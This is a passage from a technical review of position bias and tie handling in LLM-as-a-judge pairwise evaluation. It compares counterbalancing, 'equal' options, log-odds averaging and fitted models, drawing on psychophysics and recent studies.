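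Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a learned way to express indifference. In their example, GPT-4o chose between a car and various amounts of money. It took the car over $1,000, answered "A" in both orders when offered $3,000, and took the money in both orders when offered $10,000. GPT-4o evidently had preferences about money and cars, and it chose by letter only when the two options were close in value.

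Mazeika and colleagues draw their main evidence from a Thurstonian model fitted to the choices. Across many language models, it predicted new choices much better when they averaged the two orders, so that answering "A" in both orders counted as a 50–50 preference. They call this strong evidence for indifference.

A constant pull towards one letter would explain the result just as well. It too would decide only the close pairs, and averaging would improve the fit by cancelling much of it. GPT-4o might have slightly preferred the car to $3,000 and still answered "A" both times because the pull was stronger. The two observers in the table above show the same ambiguity, and more forced choices would not resolve it.

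If answering "A" in both orders means "no preference", then a model offered a neutral answer should use it on those pairs and keep its preferences on the others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) offered GPT-4o a neutral answer in a related experiment. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. In the new experiment, GPT-4o compared every pair of 11 countries in both orders, on a four-point scale without a midpoint and a five-point scale with one. It answered "no preference" for every pair on the five-point scale but ranked some countries above others on the four-point scale.

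The paper concludes that the forced format created the ranking. But if GPT-4o had been guessing based on the options' positions, its guesses would have cancelled out across the two orders and left the countries roughly tied. So unless the ranking was noise, some preference about the countries seems to have influenced the forced answers. GPT-4o may have given neutral answers because it was trained to say that all lives have equal value, rather than because it detected no difference.

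*Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their values. The share of neutral answers ranged from 48% to 100%. The paper takes this as a sign that forced choices mask indifference or uncertainty. The wide range also suggests that some models give neutral answers more readily than others, and a model may answer "depends" because the question lacks detail.

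### Adding "equal" to an AI judge

Zarei and colleagues tested the "equal" option directly in their experiment on *Guardian* summaries. With three answers, a judge can contradict itself by picking the same slot in both orders, or by answering "equal" in one order and naming a winner in the other. Zarei and colleagues add the two kinds of contradiction together as total order disagreement.

Simply adding "equal" to the question of which summary was better overall raised total disagreement in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout. With the article first, GPT-5-mini picked the same slot twice on 13% of pairs instead of 27%. But it answered "equal" in only one order on another 26%, so total disagreement rose from 27% to 39%.

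DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the new option. With the article first, it answered "equal" on one of 1,200 pairs, yet its flip rate rose from 53% to 70% and its first-slot share from 76% to 85%. With the article last, GPT-4o-mini answered "equal" in only 0.5% of its verdicts, but its first-slot share rose from 37% to 60%, so it went from favoring the second slot to favoring the first. Chance variation can't explain that reversal, because on a sample of the same material, repeating an identical prompt changed about 2% of GPT-4o-mini's decided verdicts, while adding the option changed 24% of them.

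These results contradict the indecision model's assumption that observers first form a judgment and that the available answers affect only how they report it. If that were true of these judges, adding an "equal" option could change verdicts for either slot to "equal" but could not move verdicts from one slot to the other. A developer therefore can't assume that adding "equal" to a forced-choice judge only removes its guesses.

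The option worked much better when combined with two other changes. The judge first wrote an assessment, or reflection, of each summary on its own, then compared the summaries separately on informativeness, consistency, coherence and fluency. Because the judge wrote each reflection without seeing the other summary, Zarei and colleagues could use the same two reflections in both orders. The table shows total disagreement when judges compared the summaries criterion by criterion. The last column shows how often the same summary won in both orders with "equal" and reflection combined.

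| Judge and position of article | Neither | "Equal" only | Reflection only | Both | Same winner twice, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, before | 73.8% | 44.7% | 61.6% | 36.0% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, after | 82.2% | 61.1% | 63.2% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, before | 40.3% | 32.1% | 26.7% | 18.2% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, after | 49.9% | 52.8% | 34.5% | 27.8% | 13.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, before | 32.8% | 19.1% | 40.9% | 11.4% | 25.0% |
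| GPT-OSS-120b, after | 34.1% | 21.8% | 39.2% | 12.1% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, before | 40.3% | 35.6% | 45.1% | 18.1% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, after | 37.5% | 48.0% | 30.9% | 13.0% | 29.2% |

The combination cut disagreement by 44% to 65%. Those figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because asking about separate criteria had already raised disagreement in seven of the eight settings. With the article first, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with itself on 28% of pairs when Zarei and colleagues just asked which summary was better, and on 36% with the full procedure.

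Most of the new consistency came from ties. With both reflection and the "equal" option, the judges answered "equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and named a consistent winner on only 9% to 29%. With reflection but no "equal" option, they had named a consistent winner on 37% to 73%. Ties were more common on the easier criteria. Median disagreement was 4% on fluency but 43% on informativeness, where the judge had to work out which facts each summary had kept.

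With the article last, GPT-4o-mini named a winner in both orders on about 18% of comparisons, but on half of those it picked the same slot twice, so its preferred answer changed with the order. These verdicts should have been reliable if it had answered "equal" instead of guessing. Zarei and colleagues had no human ratings, so nobody knows how many of the ties were correct.

A tied pair may still contain a difference the judge can detect. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge that scored responses one at a time and often gave two of them the same score. When asked to compare the responses directly on 3,662 such pairs whose reference ratings differed, the judge picked a winner 98% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy. Those ties came from a coarse scoring scale, so the result does not show what happens when a pairwise judge answers "equal".

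### Sensitivity and criterion

An "equal" option might change a judge's sensitivity or its criterion, two terms from signal detection theory. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average evidence in two situations, such as a real difference and no difference, divided by the noise. The criterion is the amount of evidence a judge requires before it gives an answer. In an experiment with people, raising the penalty for false alarms should shift the criterion but not change sensitivity, while blurring the stimulus should reduce sensitivity.

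For a judge with three answers, the boundaries δ₁ and δ₂ are criteria. Moving them apart reduces false preferences between equal items but also makes the judge miss real differences. The table applies the indecision model's formulas to pairs with no difference and pairs with a lead of 2.

| Judge | Names a winner on equal pairs | Picks the better item | Picks the worse item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries at ±1 | 48% | 76% | 2% |
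| Boundaries at ±2 | 16% | 50% | 0.2% |
| Boundaries at ±3 | 3% | 24% | under 0.1% |
| Boundaries at ±2, half the sensitivity | 16% | 24% | 2% |

A drop in detection from 76% to 24% could come from wider boundaries alone or from wider boundaries combined with lower sensitivity. Here, the rate of false preferences on equal pairs distinguishes the two: it is 3% in the first case and 16% in the second. This comparison fails if the judge never names a winner on equal pairs, because a rate of zero sets only a minimum width for the undecided zone.

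Settings that should affect only the criterion may do more in a language model. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether temperature acts like a payoff in a human experiment. Across 168,000 answers to factual questions from three small models, raising the temperature shifted the criterion but also changed how well the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Temperature changes the answers themselves, so the model is no longer assessing the same material. Zarei and colleagues varied reasoning effort instead. On identical pairs, GPT-OSS-120b answered "equal" in 12.7% of verdicts at low effort and 2.3% at high effort, though they ran each setting only once.

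### Identical pairs and equally good pairs

The simplest test for false preferences is to give the judge the same text twice. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) call a preference between identical texts "dark current", after the current that flows in a light detector in the dark. In a small exploratory study, three open models each judged 40 pairs of identical texts, with ties allowed, and answered "tie" every time.

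Llama-3.1-8B named a winner in all 40 pairs of empty answers and all 40 pairs of answers containing only spaces. Combining these with the ordinary texts would have given a false-preference rate of 67%, all of it from blank answers.

Usami and colleagues also used 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same number of requirements on a checklist. They showed each pair in both orders and split the false preferences into three groups. A judge could pick the same answer twice, pick the same slot twice, or name a winner in one order only. Counting individual verdicts,

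$$\text{false-preference rate} = \text{same answer twice} + \text{same slot twice} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{winner in one order only})$$

| Judge | False-preference rate | Same answer twice | Same slot twice | Winner in one order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 2 pairs | 58 pairs | 0 pairs |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99% | 27 pairs | 32 pairs | 1 pair |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 26% | 0 pairs | 5 pairs | 21 pairs |

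All three judges had passed the test with identical texts, so that test is a poor guide to how a judge handles answers that differ in wording but not in quality. Splitting the false preferences by type also distinguishes judges with nearly the same total. Llama-3.1-8B's false preferences were almost all for a slot, while nearly half of Qwen2.5-14B's were for a particular answer. Some of the preferences for a particular answer could be legitimate, because two answers can meet the same number of requirements without being equally good.

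A stricter prompt reduced Qwen2.5-32B's false preferences from 26% to zero. It also made the judge less likely to pick the better of two answers that differed by one requirement. That rate fell from 94% to 50%, and the missed cases became ties. Wider boundaries would produce this result, but Usami and colleagues note that they have too little data from the strict prompt to rule out a loss of sensitivity as well.

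Their main study compared neutral and strict prompts on 102 new items from RewardBench 2, and they later ran the same items on two more judges. The table counts verdicts on pairs with a known better response, out of 204 for each prompt.

| Judge | Neutral prompt: correct / tie / wrong | Strict prompt: correct / tie / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 168 / 1 / 35 | 120 / 67 / 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 178 / 3 / 23 | 162 / 14 / 28 |
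| Qwen3.8 | 185 / 1 / 18 | 183 / 2 / 19 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 182 / 12 / 10 | 177 / 15 / 12 |

(One strict verdict from Qwen2.5-32B was invalid.) For that judge, the strict prompt prevented 19 wrong verdicts but also 48 correct ones. It could not improve results on identical texts, since no judge in the original study had named a winner on any of them, even with the neutral prompt. The other three judges made slightly more errors with the strict prompt. These increases are small enough to be chance, but wider boundaries alone could not cause them, because they can only turn errors into ties. The two judges added later lost little, so the harm from a strict prompt varies greatly between judges.

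The strict prompt also made Qwen2.5-32B more dependent on order. Its accuracy was 87% in one order and 78% in the other with the neutral prompt, compared with 46% and 72% with the strict prompt. Most of the additional ties occurred in one order, as would happen if one boundary had moved further than the other. Usami and colleagues caution that their tests can't exclude carryover between calls or drift in the serving system.

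An "equal" option can also work almost perfectly. In another experiment, Usami and colleagues gave three judges pairs of short programs whose behaviour they had checked on every permitted input. All three answered "tie" in both orders on all 96 pairs of differently written but equivalent programs, with both the neutral and the strict prompt. When one program was faulty, GPT-OSS-120b always picked the correct one and Qwen3.8 did so at least 95% of the time. However, the programs came from eight simple templates, and correctness is a much clearer standard than summary quality.

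### Ties on differences that people can see

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* used human judgments to measure the downside of ties. It studied a preference for answers with citations rather than an order effect, but the remedy was similar. Its prompts told judges, with increasing firmness, to ignore the citations and answer "tie" if the substance was equal.

The main test used 100 pairs in which both answers reached the correct conclusion. The answer without citations gave the full chain of evidence, while the one with citations omitted or weakened a step. Two people independently preferred the fuller answer in 91 of the pairs. With the firmest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash picked the fuller answer in 11% to 15% of verdicts and GPT-5.5 in 2%; otherwise they almost always answered "tie". Without a warning about citations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had picked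 the fuller answer every time.

That result is unsurprising because the firmest prompt practically demanded ties. The next firmest prompt told judges to put correctness first and is closer to what a developer might use. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the fuller answer in 71.5% of verdicts and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 79%. By the paper's count, Claude answered "tie" in at least one order on 42 of the 100 pairs, and only about 12% of those ties matched a tie by the human raters.

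A developer who tested only on obvious errors could easily miss this drawback of the stricter prompt, because the commercial judges stayed at least 93% accurate when one answer was plainly wrong. Ties were also the right answer on another set of 100 pairs, where the human raters usually saw no clear winner. With moderately strict prompts, the judges tied on 96% to 100% of those pairs.

A two-step procedure recovered the missing resolution. A model first rewrote each answer as a record of its conclusion, reasoning and supporting evidence, without the citations, and a judge then compared the records. The judges picked the fuller answer in at least 96.5% of verdicts. However, the first step explicitly listed missing evidence, which did part of the judging in advance, so the result doesn't prove that the single-step judges had detected the difference without reporting it. The procedure also used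 about four times as many tokens.

The reflection step in the experiment by Zarei and colleagues has a similar structure, since the judge assesses each summary before either is assigned a position. Neither result shows that the two-step procedure would change order effects, because the final comparison still puts one record first.

### When "equal" removes the order effect

An "equal" option removes an order effect if the effect came from guessing and the judge answers "equal" only when a pair has no difference that matters. Its other verdicts should then stay the same when the order is swapped, and it should still detect small differences as often as before. The comparison of short programs comes closest to meeting these conditions. If the judge also answers "equal" for pairs with real differences, the option has moved its threshold for picking a winner, and fewer flips are no evidence of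 better judgment. A developer can check this by testing the judge in both orders on pairs of known quality, including some whose members are equally good but worded differently and some with small but real differences.

Mishandling ties can distort the quality estimates even when the judge uses "equal" exactly as the indecision model describes. Suppose one item leads another by 1, and the boundaries for "equal" are at −1 and 1. The better item wins 50% of comparisons, loses 8% and ties 42%. Counting each tie as half a win, as Fechner did with undecided answers, gives the item a score of 71%, which Thurstone's formula converts to a lead of 0.79. Discarding the ties gives it 86% of the decided comparisons and a lead of 1.55. With boundaries at −2 and 2, the two methods give leads of 0.40 and 2.13, although the true lead is still 1.

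Fitting the boundaries along with the scores would recover the true lead of 1 in either case, provided the analyst kept ties as a separate answer. Forcing the same judge to guess and averaging over both orders would also give 71%, however strongly its guesses favoured one slot.

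## What averaging over both orders removes and what it hides

Counterbalancing works best on a judge that guesses when it sees no difference. Suppose a judge compares responses X and Y many times. It perceives X as better on 30% of trials and Y as better on 20%. On the other 50%, it sees no difference and guesses. When it guesses, it picks the first response 90% of the time. X then wins 75% of trials when it comes first (30% plus 90% of 50%) and 35% when it comes second (30% plus 10% of 50%), for an average of 55%.

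Write *d* for the share of trials on which the judge perceives X as better, *u* for the share on which it is undecided, and κ for the share of guesses that go to the first slot. Then

$$\frac{(d+\kappa u) + (d+(1-\kappa)u)}{2} = d + \frac{u}{2}$$

Averaging removes the effect of the guessing habit κ, however strong the habit is. The 55% is exactly what X would score if the judge split its guesses evenly, or if it could answer "equal" and each tie counted as half a win. The cancellation works only if *d* and *u* are the same in both orders. If the judge also needs more evidence to choose one slot than the other, some of the distortion stays in the average.

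### A constant lean

Now suppose the judge never guesses but has a constant bias that adds 2 to the log-odds of choosing whichever response comes first. The table shows three pairs in which X is better than the other response by different amounts.

| X's true lead | Win rate without the lean | X first | X second | Average | Lead implied by the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 95% | 27% | 61% | 0.45 |
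| 2 | 88% | 98% | 50% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 3 | 95% | 99% | 73% | 86% | 1.83 |

The lean toward the first slot helps X as often as it hurts, but not by the same amount. In the top row, being first can raise X's win rate by only 22 points, because the rate cannot go above 100%, while being second lowers it by 46. Averaging the two percentages therefore understates every lead.

Averaging over both orders shrinks small leads the most, proportionally. For nearly even pairs, it multiplies the lead by 4*P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the chance that the judge picks the first slot on an even pair. Here *P* is 88%, so only 42% of the lead remains. Very large leads all shrink by about 1.3.

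The leads implied by the averages also don't add up. If X leads Y by 1 and Y leads Z by 2, X should lead Z by 3. The averages give leads of 0.45, 1.05 and 1.83, but the first two sum to only 1.50. No set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces all three, so an analyst might conclude that the judge's preferences are inconsistent, even though the lean alone causes the mismatch.

Averaging the log-odds instead of the percentages solves the problem. In the top row, X's log-odds are 3 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second, so their average is 1. The averages in the other two rows are 2 and 3.

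Within any one pair, the better response still gets the higher averaged percentage. Comparing percentages across pairs is riskier, because the judge's lean can change with the task and the prompt. A model that leads a baseline by 1 scores 61% if the judge's lean is 2, while a model that leads it by 0.5 scores 62% if the judge has no lean.

### Unequal weights

A judge that gives the two slots different weights has a lean that depends on how good the responses are. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and a constant preference *c* for the first slot, response *i* beats response *j* with log-odds of $w_1q_i - w_2q_j + c$ when it comes first and $w_2q_i - w_1q_j - c$ when it comes second. The average of the two is

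$$\frac{w_1+w_2}{2}\,(q_i - q_j)$$

Averaging over both orders removes the constant and leaves the judgment of an order-free judge that gives each slot the average weight. This holds only if quality affects the log-odds linearly, as the formula assumes.

Averaged percentages do worse. The table uses weights of 0.8 and 1, no constant preference, and three pairs whose members differ in quality by one unit.

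| Qualities | Better response first | Better response second | Lead from averaged percentages | Averaged log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 69% | 73% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 and 4 | 50% | 86% | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 10 and 9 | 27% | 94% | 0.43 | 0.90 |

The same difference in quality looks half as large between two excellent responses as between two mediocre ones. If a benchmark used such a judge and averaged its win rates, the strongest models would appear closer in quality than they are. Nobody has yet shown that current judges weight the slots this way, but a counterbalanced win rate would not reveal it if they did.

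### Random order, both orders, and averaged probabilities

A developer can counterbalance by choosing the order at random for each comparison or by running every pair both ways. Both methods give the same expected score, but running both orders is somewhat more precise for a given pair. With 200 verdicts from the guessing judge, the standard error of X's win rate is 3.5 percentage points if the order is random each time and 3.2 points if exactly half the verdicts use each order.

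Random order needs only one verdict per question, so the developer can cover twice as many questions for the same money. It gives no flip rate, but if the developer recorded the order, comparing the win rates for the two orders still shows which position the judge favors.

A developer who runs a judge model in both orders can combine the two finished verdicts, or can average the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer across the two orders and then take the most likely answer. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge and ties allowed. On RewardBench, combining verdicts gave an accuracy of 56.7%, counting a tie as half right, while averaging probabilities gave 73.1%.

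The whole gain from averaging probabilities instead of verdicts came from pairs on which the two orders disagreed, because both methods choose the same answer when the orders agree. If a judge is 95% sure of X in one order and 60% sure of Y in the other, the verdicts cancel out, but the averaged probabilities still favour X. A pair whose verdict changes with the order can therefore contain usable information about quality. The gain was much smaller for GPT-4o, a stronger judge, whose accuracy rose from 88.4% to 88.6% when it reasoned before answering and from 89.7% to 90.5% when it did not.

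Naming a winner from averaged probabilities raised Llama's mean squared error from 0.240 to 0.265, because a wrong winner adds four times as much squared error as a tie. Keeping the averaged probability as a graded score lowered the error to 0.222.

Averaging log-odds would handle a lean better still, but log-odds are hard to obtain. A finished verdict amounts to a probability of 0 or 1, whose log-odds are infinite. Reasoning before the answer adds to the problem, because the model then puts nearly all the probability on one winner. On RewardBench, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. The developer would then have to sample the judge's whole output, including its reasoning, many times in each order. Even so, a response that won 20 out of 20 samples would still have infinite log-odds without some correction.

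Averaged log-odds are also wrong for some judges. For the guessing judge, they give a lead of 0.24, while the order-free lead is 0.20. If that judge never preferred Y and always guessed the first slot, X would win every trial where it came first, so its average log-odds would be infinite even though the judge was undecided on most trials.

### Counting a flip as a tie, or discarding it

Many developers count a pair as a tie if the verdict flips when the order is swapped. If the judge must pick a winner and a tie is worth half a win, this gives the same score as averaging over both orders. Under either method, a response gets 1 if it wins in both orders, a half if it wins in one, and 0 if it loses in both. The tie rule therefore has the same strengths and weaknesses as averaging, even though it looks stricter.

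The two calculations differ only when the judge may answer "equal". If it picks X in one order and calls a tie in the other, averaging gives X three quarters of a win. *LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025), a method for grading student essays by comparing them in pairs, counts such a pair as a tie.

They tested their rule with five judge models on two collections of human-graded essays. Reversing the order changed between 10.4% and 51.4% of the verdicts. They measured agreement with the human grades by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction improved agreement in seven of the ten combinations of model and collection, but the changes ranged only from −0.006 to +0.026. Mistral-7B, the least consistent judge, improved the most, with kappa rising from 0.510 to 0.536 on the collection where it changed half its verdicts.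 GPT-4o-mini's agreement fell slightly on both collections.

Such small gains don't show that the order effects were harmless. Shibata and Miyamura drew their pairs at random from all possible ordered pairs, so each essay came first about as often as second. Much of the lean toward one position would have averaged out over the 5,000 comparisons without the correction. They also stretched the final scores to fill the grading scale, which undoes any compression that affects all essays equally.

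Discarding flipped pairs has a quite different effect. Suppose that the judge's verdicts in the two orders are independent and that X wins with probability $p_1$ when first and $p_2$ when second. Among the pairs with a consistent winner, X's log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{p_1p_2}{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)} = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} + \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

This is the sum of the log-odds in the two orders, or twice their average. With a lean of 2 and a true lead of 1, 71% of the trials flip, and X wins 88% of the rest, which gives a measured lead of 2. Discarding flips cancels the lean but doubles the measured lead. The next table compares the three calculations for one example of each kind of judge.

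| Judge | Order-free lead | Averaged percentages, or flips as ties | Averaged log-odds | Flips discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased guessing | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Constant lean of 2 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Unequal weights, qualities 10 and 9 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.80 |

Halving the last column gives the averaged log-odds, but only for repeated, independent judgments of one pair. Benchmarks usually run the judge once in each order on many different questions, often at temperature zero, and both rules can then give the wrong winner.

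Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions. Model X's response is better by 3 on 40 of them, and model Y's is better by 1 on the other 60. At temperature zero, a judge with no order bias would always pick the better response, so Y would win 60% of the questions. The same judge with a lean of 2 toward the first response picks X in both orders on the 40 questions where X is better, because X's advantage is larger than the lean. On the other 60, Y's advantage is smaller than the lean, so the judge picks whichever response comes first. Counting those 60 questions as ties gives X 70% of the points, and discarding them gives X 100%.

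### The objection to pooled data in psychophysics

Psychologists who measure perception have long pooled the two orders for the same reason AI developers do. In 2009, Ulrich and Vorberg argued that pooling can seriously contaminate the difference limen, the usual measure of sensitivity. *Improving the estimation of psychometric functions in 2AFC discrimination tasks* (2011) reviews and extends their work.

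The pooled psychometric function is the average of the functions for the two orders. Suppose the standard and the comparison are identical and a participant picks whichever comes first 70% of the time. The participant then picks the comparison on 70% of trials when it comes first and on 30% when it comes second, which averages to 50%. The pooled function is therefore 50% when the standard and the comparison are equal, however strong the order effect is. Ulrich called this a tautology of the method.

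The same tautology undermines an obvious test of an AI judge. Suppose a developer has a forced-choice judge compare a response with an exact copy of itself in both orders, then averages the verdicts. The expected result is 50% for any judge, including one whose verdicts don't depend on the responses.

Pooling does flatten the slope. The invented participant from the section on human comparisons had only a Type A effect, with points of subjective equality at 480 and 520 milliseconds and a difference limen of 44 milliseconds in both orders. The pooled curve has a limen of 46 milliseconds, which is a minor error. If the two points were at 440 and 560 milliseconds, the pooled limen would be 67 milliseconds, and the participant would seem much less sensitive than in either order alone. A constant lean compresses an AI judge's win rates in the same way.

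The participant with only a Type B effect had a limen of 33 milliseconds in one order and 55 in the other. Pooling the two orders gives a limen of 42 milliseconds and a curve centred on the standard, so the pooled results hide the difference in sensitivity.

Ulrich and Vorberg propose fitting a separate curve for each order and requiring the average of the two curves to pass through 50% when the stimuli are equal. The average of the two limens is then free of the order effect.

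*Improving the estimation of psychometric functions in 2AFC discrimination tasks* keeps the separate curves but drops the requirement, because two items can be equal in the property being compared and still look unequal. In one earlier experiment, people judged a vertical line longer than a horizontal line of the same length on 88% to 96% of trials, pooled over both orders. The amended method estimates the point of equality from the data. AI judging needs this amendment too, because any two responses differ in much besides quality, and nobody knows in advance which pairs are equal in quality.

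*The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* states that order effects "make aggregated data uninterpretable". It extends the objection to fitting a separate curve for each order when the data come from forced choices, because biased guesses can shift each curve without any change in perception. The claim is too strong if the aim is only to learn which of two items a person perceives as greater, since the average usually gets the direction right. But it is fair when the size of the difference matters, because two people with the same pooled curve can differ in sensitivity, in criterion, or in how they guess.

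### Position lock that looks like neutrality

The guessing judge at the start of this section was undecided on half the trials. Suppose a second judge ignores both responses on half the trials, picking the first slot 90% of the time, and prefers X 60% of the time on the other half. X again wins 75% of trials when first and 35% when second, and the average is again 55%. But if this judge read the responses every time and had no order bias, it would pick X 60% of the time. Averaging gives X half a win for each trial on which the judge ignored the responses, but that credit is right only when the judge has compared them and sees no difference. Both judges produce the same win rates in each order, so those rates can't show which kind of judge produced them.

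Won, Jang and Kim (2026) show in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* how this confusion can distort a published result. They studied moral and practical preferences, not judgments of quality. They gave nine language models 18 dilemmas, each with two options labelled A and B, and required a one-letter answer. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times, with the options swapped in half of the trials.

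Researchers often summarise such answers by how far they depart from an even split. The index is the average of 2|*P* − 0.5| over all dilemmas, where *P* is the share of answers that favour a given option. It is 1 for a model that always chooses the same option and 0 for one that divides its answers equally. Researchers usually take a low index to mean that the model has no firm values.

On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B on all 20 trials in each order, so its choice of option reversed when the order was swapped, and *P* was exactly 0.50. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered B on 95% of all trials, and on all 18 dilemmas its most frequent answer was the same letter in both orders. Its index was 0.06, which by itself would suggest an almost perfectly neutral model.

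Some apparent locks are due to chance. An indifferent model picks each letter about half the time, so with 20 answers per order it will have the same majority letter in both orders on about 34% of dilemmas, or about 6 of the 18. DeepSeek's 18 locks are far above that number, and Opus's 11 are probably above it (*p* ≈ 0.017). Claude Sonnet 5 had 9, which Won and colleagues treat as undetermined (*p* ≈ 0.12).

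The low scores changed when the researchers ran the models differently, so they were not stable traits. The table gives the index, with the share of locked dilemmas in brackets.

| Model | Original setup | Direct connection to the provider | Reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 (100%) | no usable answers | 0.63 (22%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 (61%) | 0.66 (39%) | 0.64 (22%) |
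| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 (50%) | 0.79 (28%) | 0.67 (17%) |

Reasoning accounts for only part of the improvement. For the two Claude models, the index rose when Won and colleagues replaced the subscription software with a direct connection, even though reasoning was off before and after the change. Enabling reasoning then reduced the locking further without raising the index. Even at the highest effort setting, Opus reasoned on only 18% of the trials.

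The paper also reports a correlation of −0.986 between locking and the index across the nine models. That number is less impressive than it looks, as Won and colleagues acknowledge, because a locked dilemma contributes almost nothing to the index by definition. The changes in the table are better evidence.

Clear disagreements between models mostly survive averaging. If two models clearly favour opposite options, position lock is unlikely to be the cause, because a locked model scores near 50%. Grok-3 disagreed with five other models in this way, and such reversals made up 73% to 88% of the measured distance between them. By the same reasoning, a counterbalanced score far from 50% is good evidence that an AI judge is reacting to the content of the responses, although it may be reacting to their length or style. Only scores near 50% leave it unclear whether the judge is position-locked.

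### Ranking items and comparing groups

Random ordering and averaging are also common when a judge rates a batch of items in one prompt instead of comparing two. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three models accept or reject each of 30 research proposals in turn, and repeated this 200 times in random orders. The order effect came partly from the judge's previous verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance.

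Li and Ding modelled the log-odds of acceptance as

$$\theta_{\text{item}} + \beta\,(\text{previous item accepted}) + \gamma\,(\text{first in batch}) + u_{\text{batch}}$$

where θ is the quality of the item and *u* allows for batches in which the judge is unusually strict or lenient. Some judges needed terms for the last three verdicts instead of only one. The fitted models predicted new batches well, with 34 of 36 observed frequencies inside their 95% prediction intervals. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the version with one previous verdict implies that in a batch of six equally good proposals, the first has a 91% chance of acceptance and the second only 42%.

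Random ordering deals with this adequately if the aim is to find the best item. Over many batches, every item gets roughly the same mix of positions and predecessors, so a better item has a higher acceptance rate. Li and Ding prove that the best item ranks first as the number of batches grows, provided its lead is large enough. In a balanced design, every item appears equally often in each position and directly after each other item. In simulations, this raised the chance of finding the best of six items by one to three percentage points over random order for a judge like Claude Haiku 4.5, but had no detectable effect for one like Gemini.

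Comparing the averages of two groups is less safe. Suppose group A has two proposals with log-odds of −4 and 0, and group B has two with log-odds of −2, so both groups have the same mean quality on that scale. Group A's acceptance rates are 2% and 50%, which average 26%, while both proposals in group B have a rate of 12%. Group A appears more than twice as good only because its proposals vary more.

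More data makes this mistake look more certain. In simulations with two groups of 15 items that had equal mean quality but different spreads, a test on averaged ratings should have had a false-positive rate of 5%. The rate was 18.1% with 30 batches and 54.9% with 150. A test based on the fitted model kept the rate between 3.8% and 5.5%, and it detected real differences about as well as the test on averaged ratings. Li and Ding generated the data from the same kind of model, which favours their method. But with enough batches, the method also worked on data from a judge with a longer memory than the fitted model allowed for.

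This bias comes from averaging percentages and does not depend on order effects, which play no part in the example of groups A and B. It is a bias only if group quality means the average log-odds. A funder who wants to know which group will have more proposals accepted needs the average acceptance rate. The same choice of measure arises with pairwise win rates. A model that narrowly beats a baseline on every question and a model that wins by a lot on some questions and loses on others can have the same mean lead but very different win rates.

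Li and Ding also tried both calculations on real data. Two statistical methods had each selected 25 links between technical terms, and human evaluators had earlier found one method's links more meaningful. Li and Ding excluded the ten links that both methods had selected, leaving 15 from each. Three judges rated these 30 links in 160 random orders.

| Judge | Averaged ratings | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
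| GPT-5.4-mini | agrees with the people | agrees with the people |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no significant difference | agrees with the people |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | significantly favours the other method | no significant difference |

The averages did worse for two of the three judges, but this is a single comparison. The human evaluation came from the paper that introduced the favoured method, and Li also co-wrote that paper. Many links received the same rating every time, so the fitted model needed prior assumptions to keep its quality estimates finite.

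### What to publish beside an averaged score

When a forced-choice judge sees every pair in both orders, a reader can check the average from four counts: how often X won twice, Y won twice, the first slot won twice, and the second slot won twice. Suppose one judge's counts over 100 trials are 55, 45, 0 and 0, and another's are 26, 16, 49 and 9. Both give X a score of 55%, but the first judge always picked the same winner in both orders, while the second flipped on 58 trials, choosing the first slot both times in 49 of them. A reader can also use the counts to calculate X's win rate in each order and its score without the flipped trials. If the judge may answer "equal", each order has three possible outcomes, so the full record is a table of nine counts.

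Refusals and unreadable answers should be counted separately. Won and colleagues found that their software had extracted a letter from replies in which Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to choose, which made one dilemma falsely appear to be a case of position lock. They also recommend reporting the software and the reasoning setting, since both changed the results.

A developer who runs each order several times should report how many pairs had the judge choose the same slot in most runs of both orders, how many would do so by chance, and which slot was repeated. An indifferent judge that guesses evenly will repeat the first slot about as often as the second, whereas DeepSeek's repeated answers were nearly all B.

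Even complete counts can't show whether a flipped pair was a close call or one the judge never examined. To find out, the developer can include pairs in which one response is plainly better, such as a correct answer and the same answer with a serious error. A judge that reads both responses but guesses on close calls should get these right in both orders. If it flips on them about as often as on the other pairs, its flips on those other pairs are poor evidence that the responses are equally good, and scoring the flipped pairs as ties will understate real differences.

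## Scaling the verdicts with a term for order

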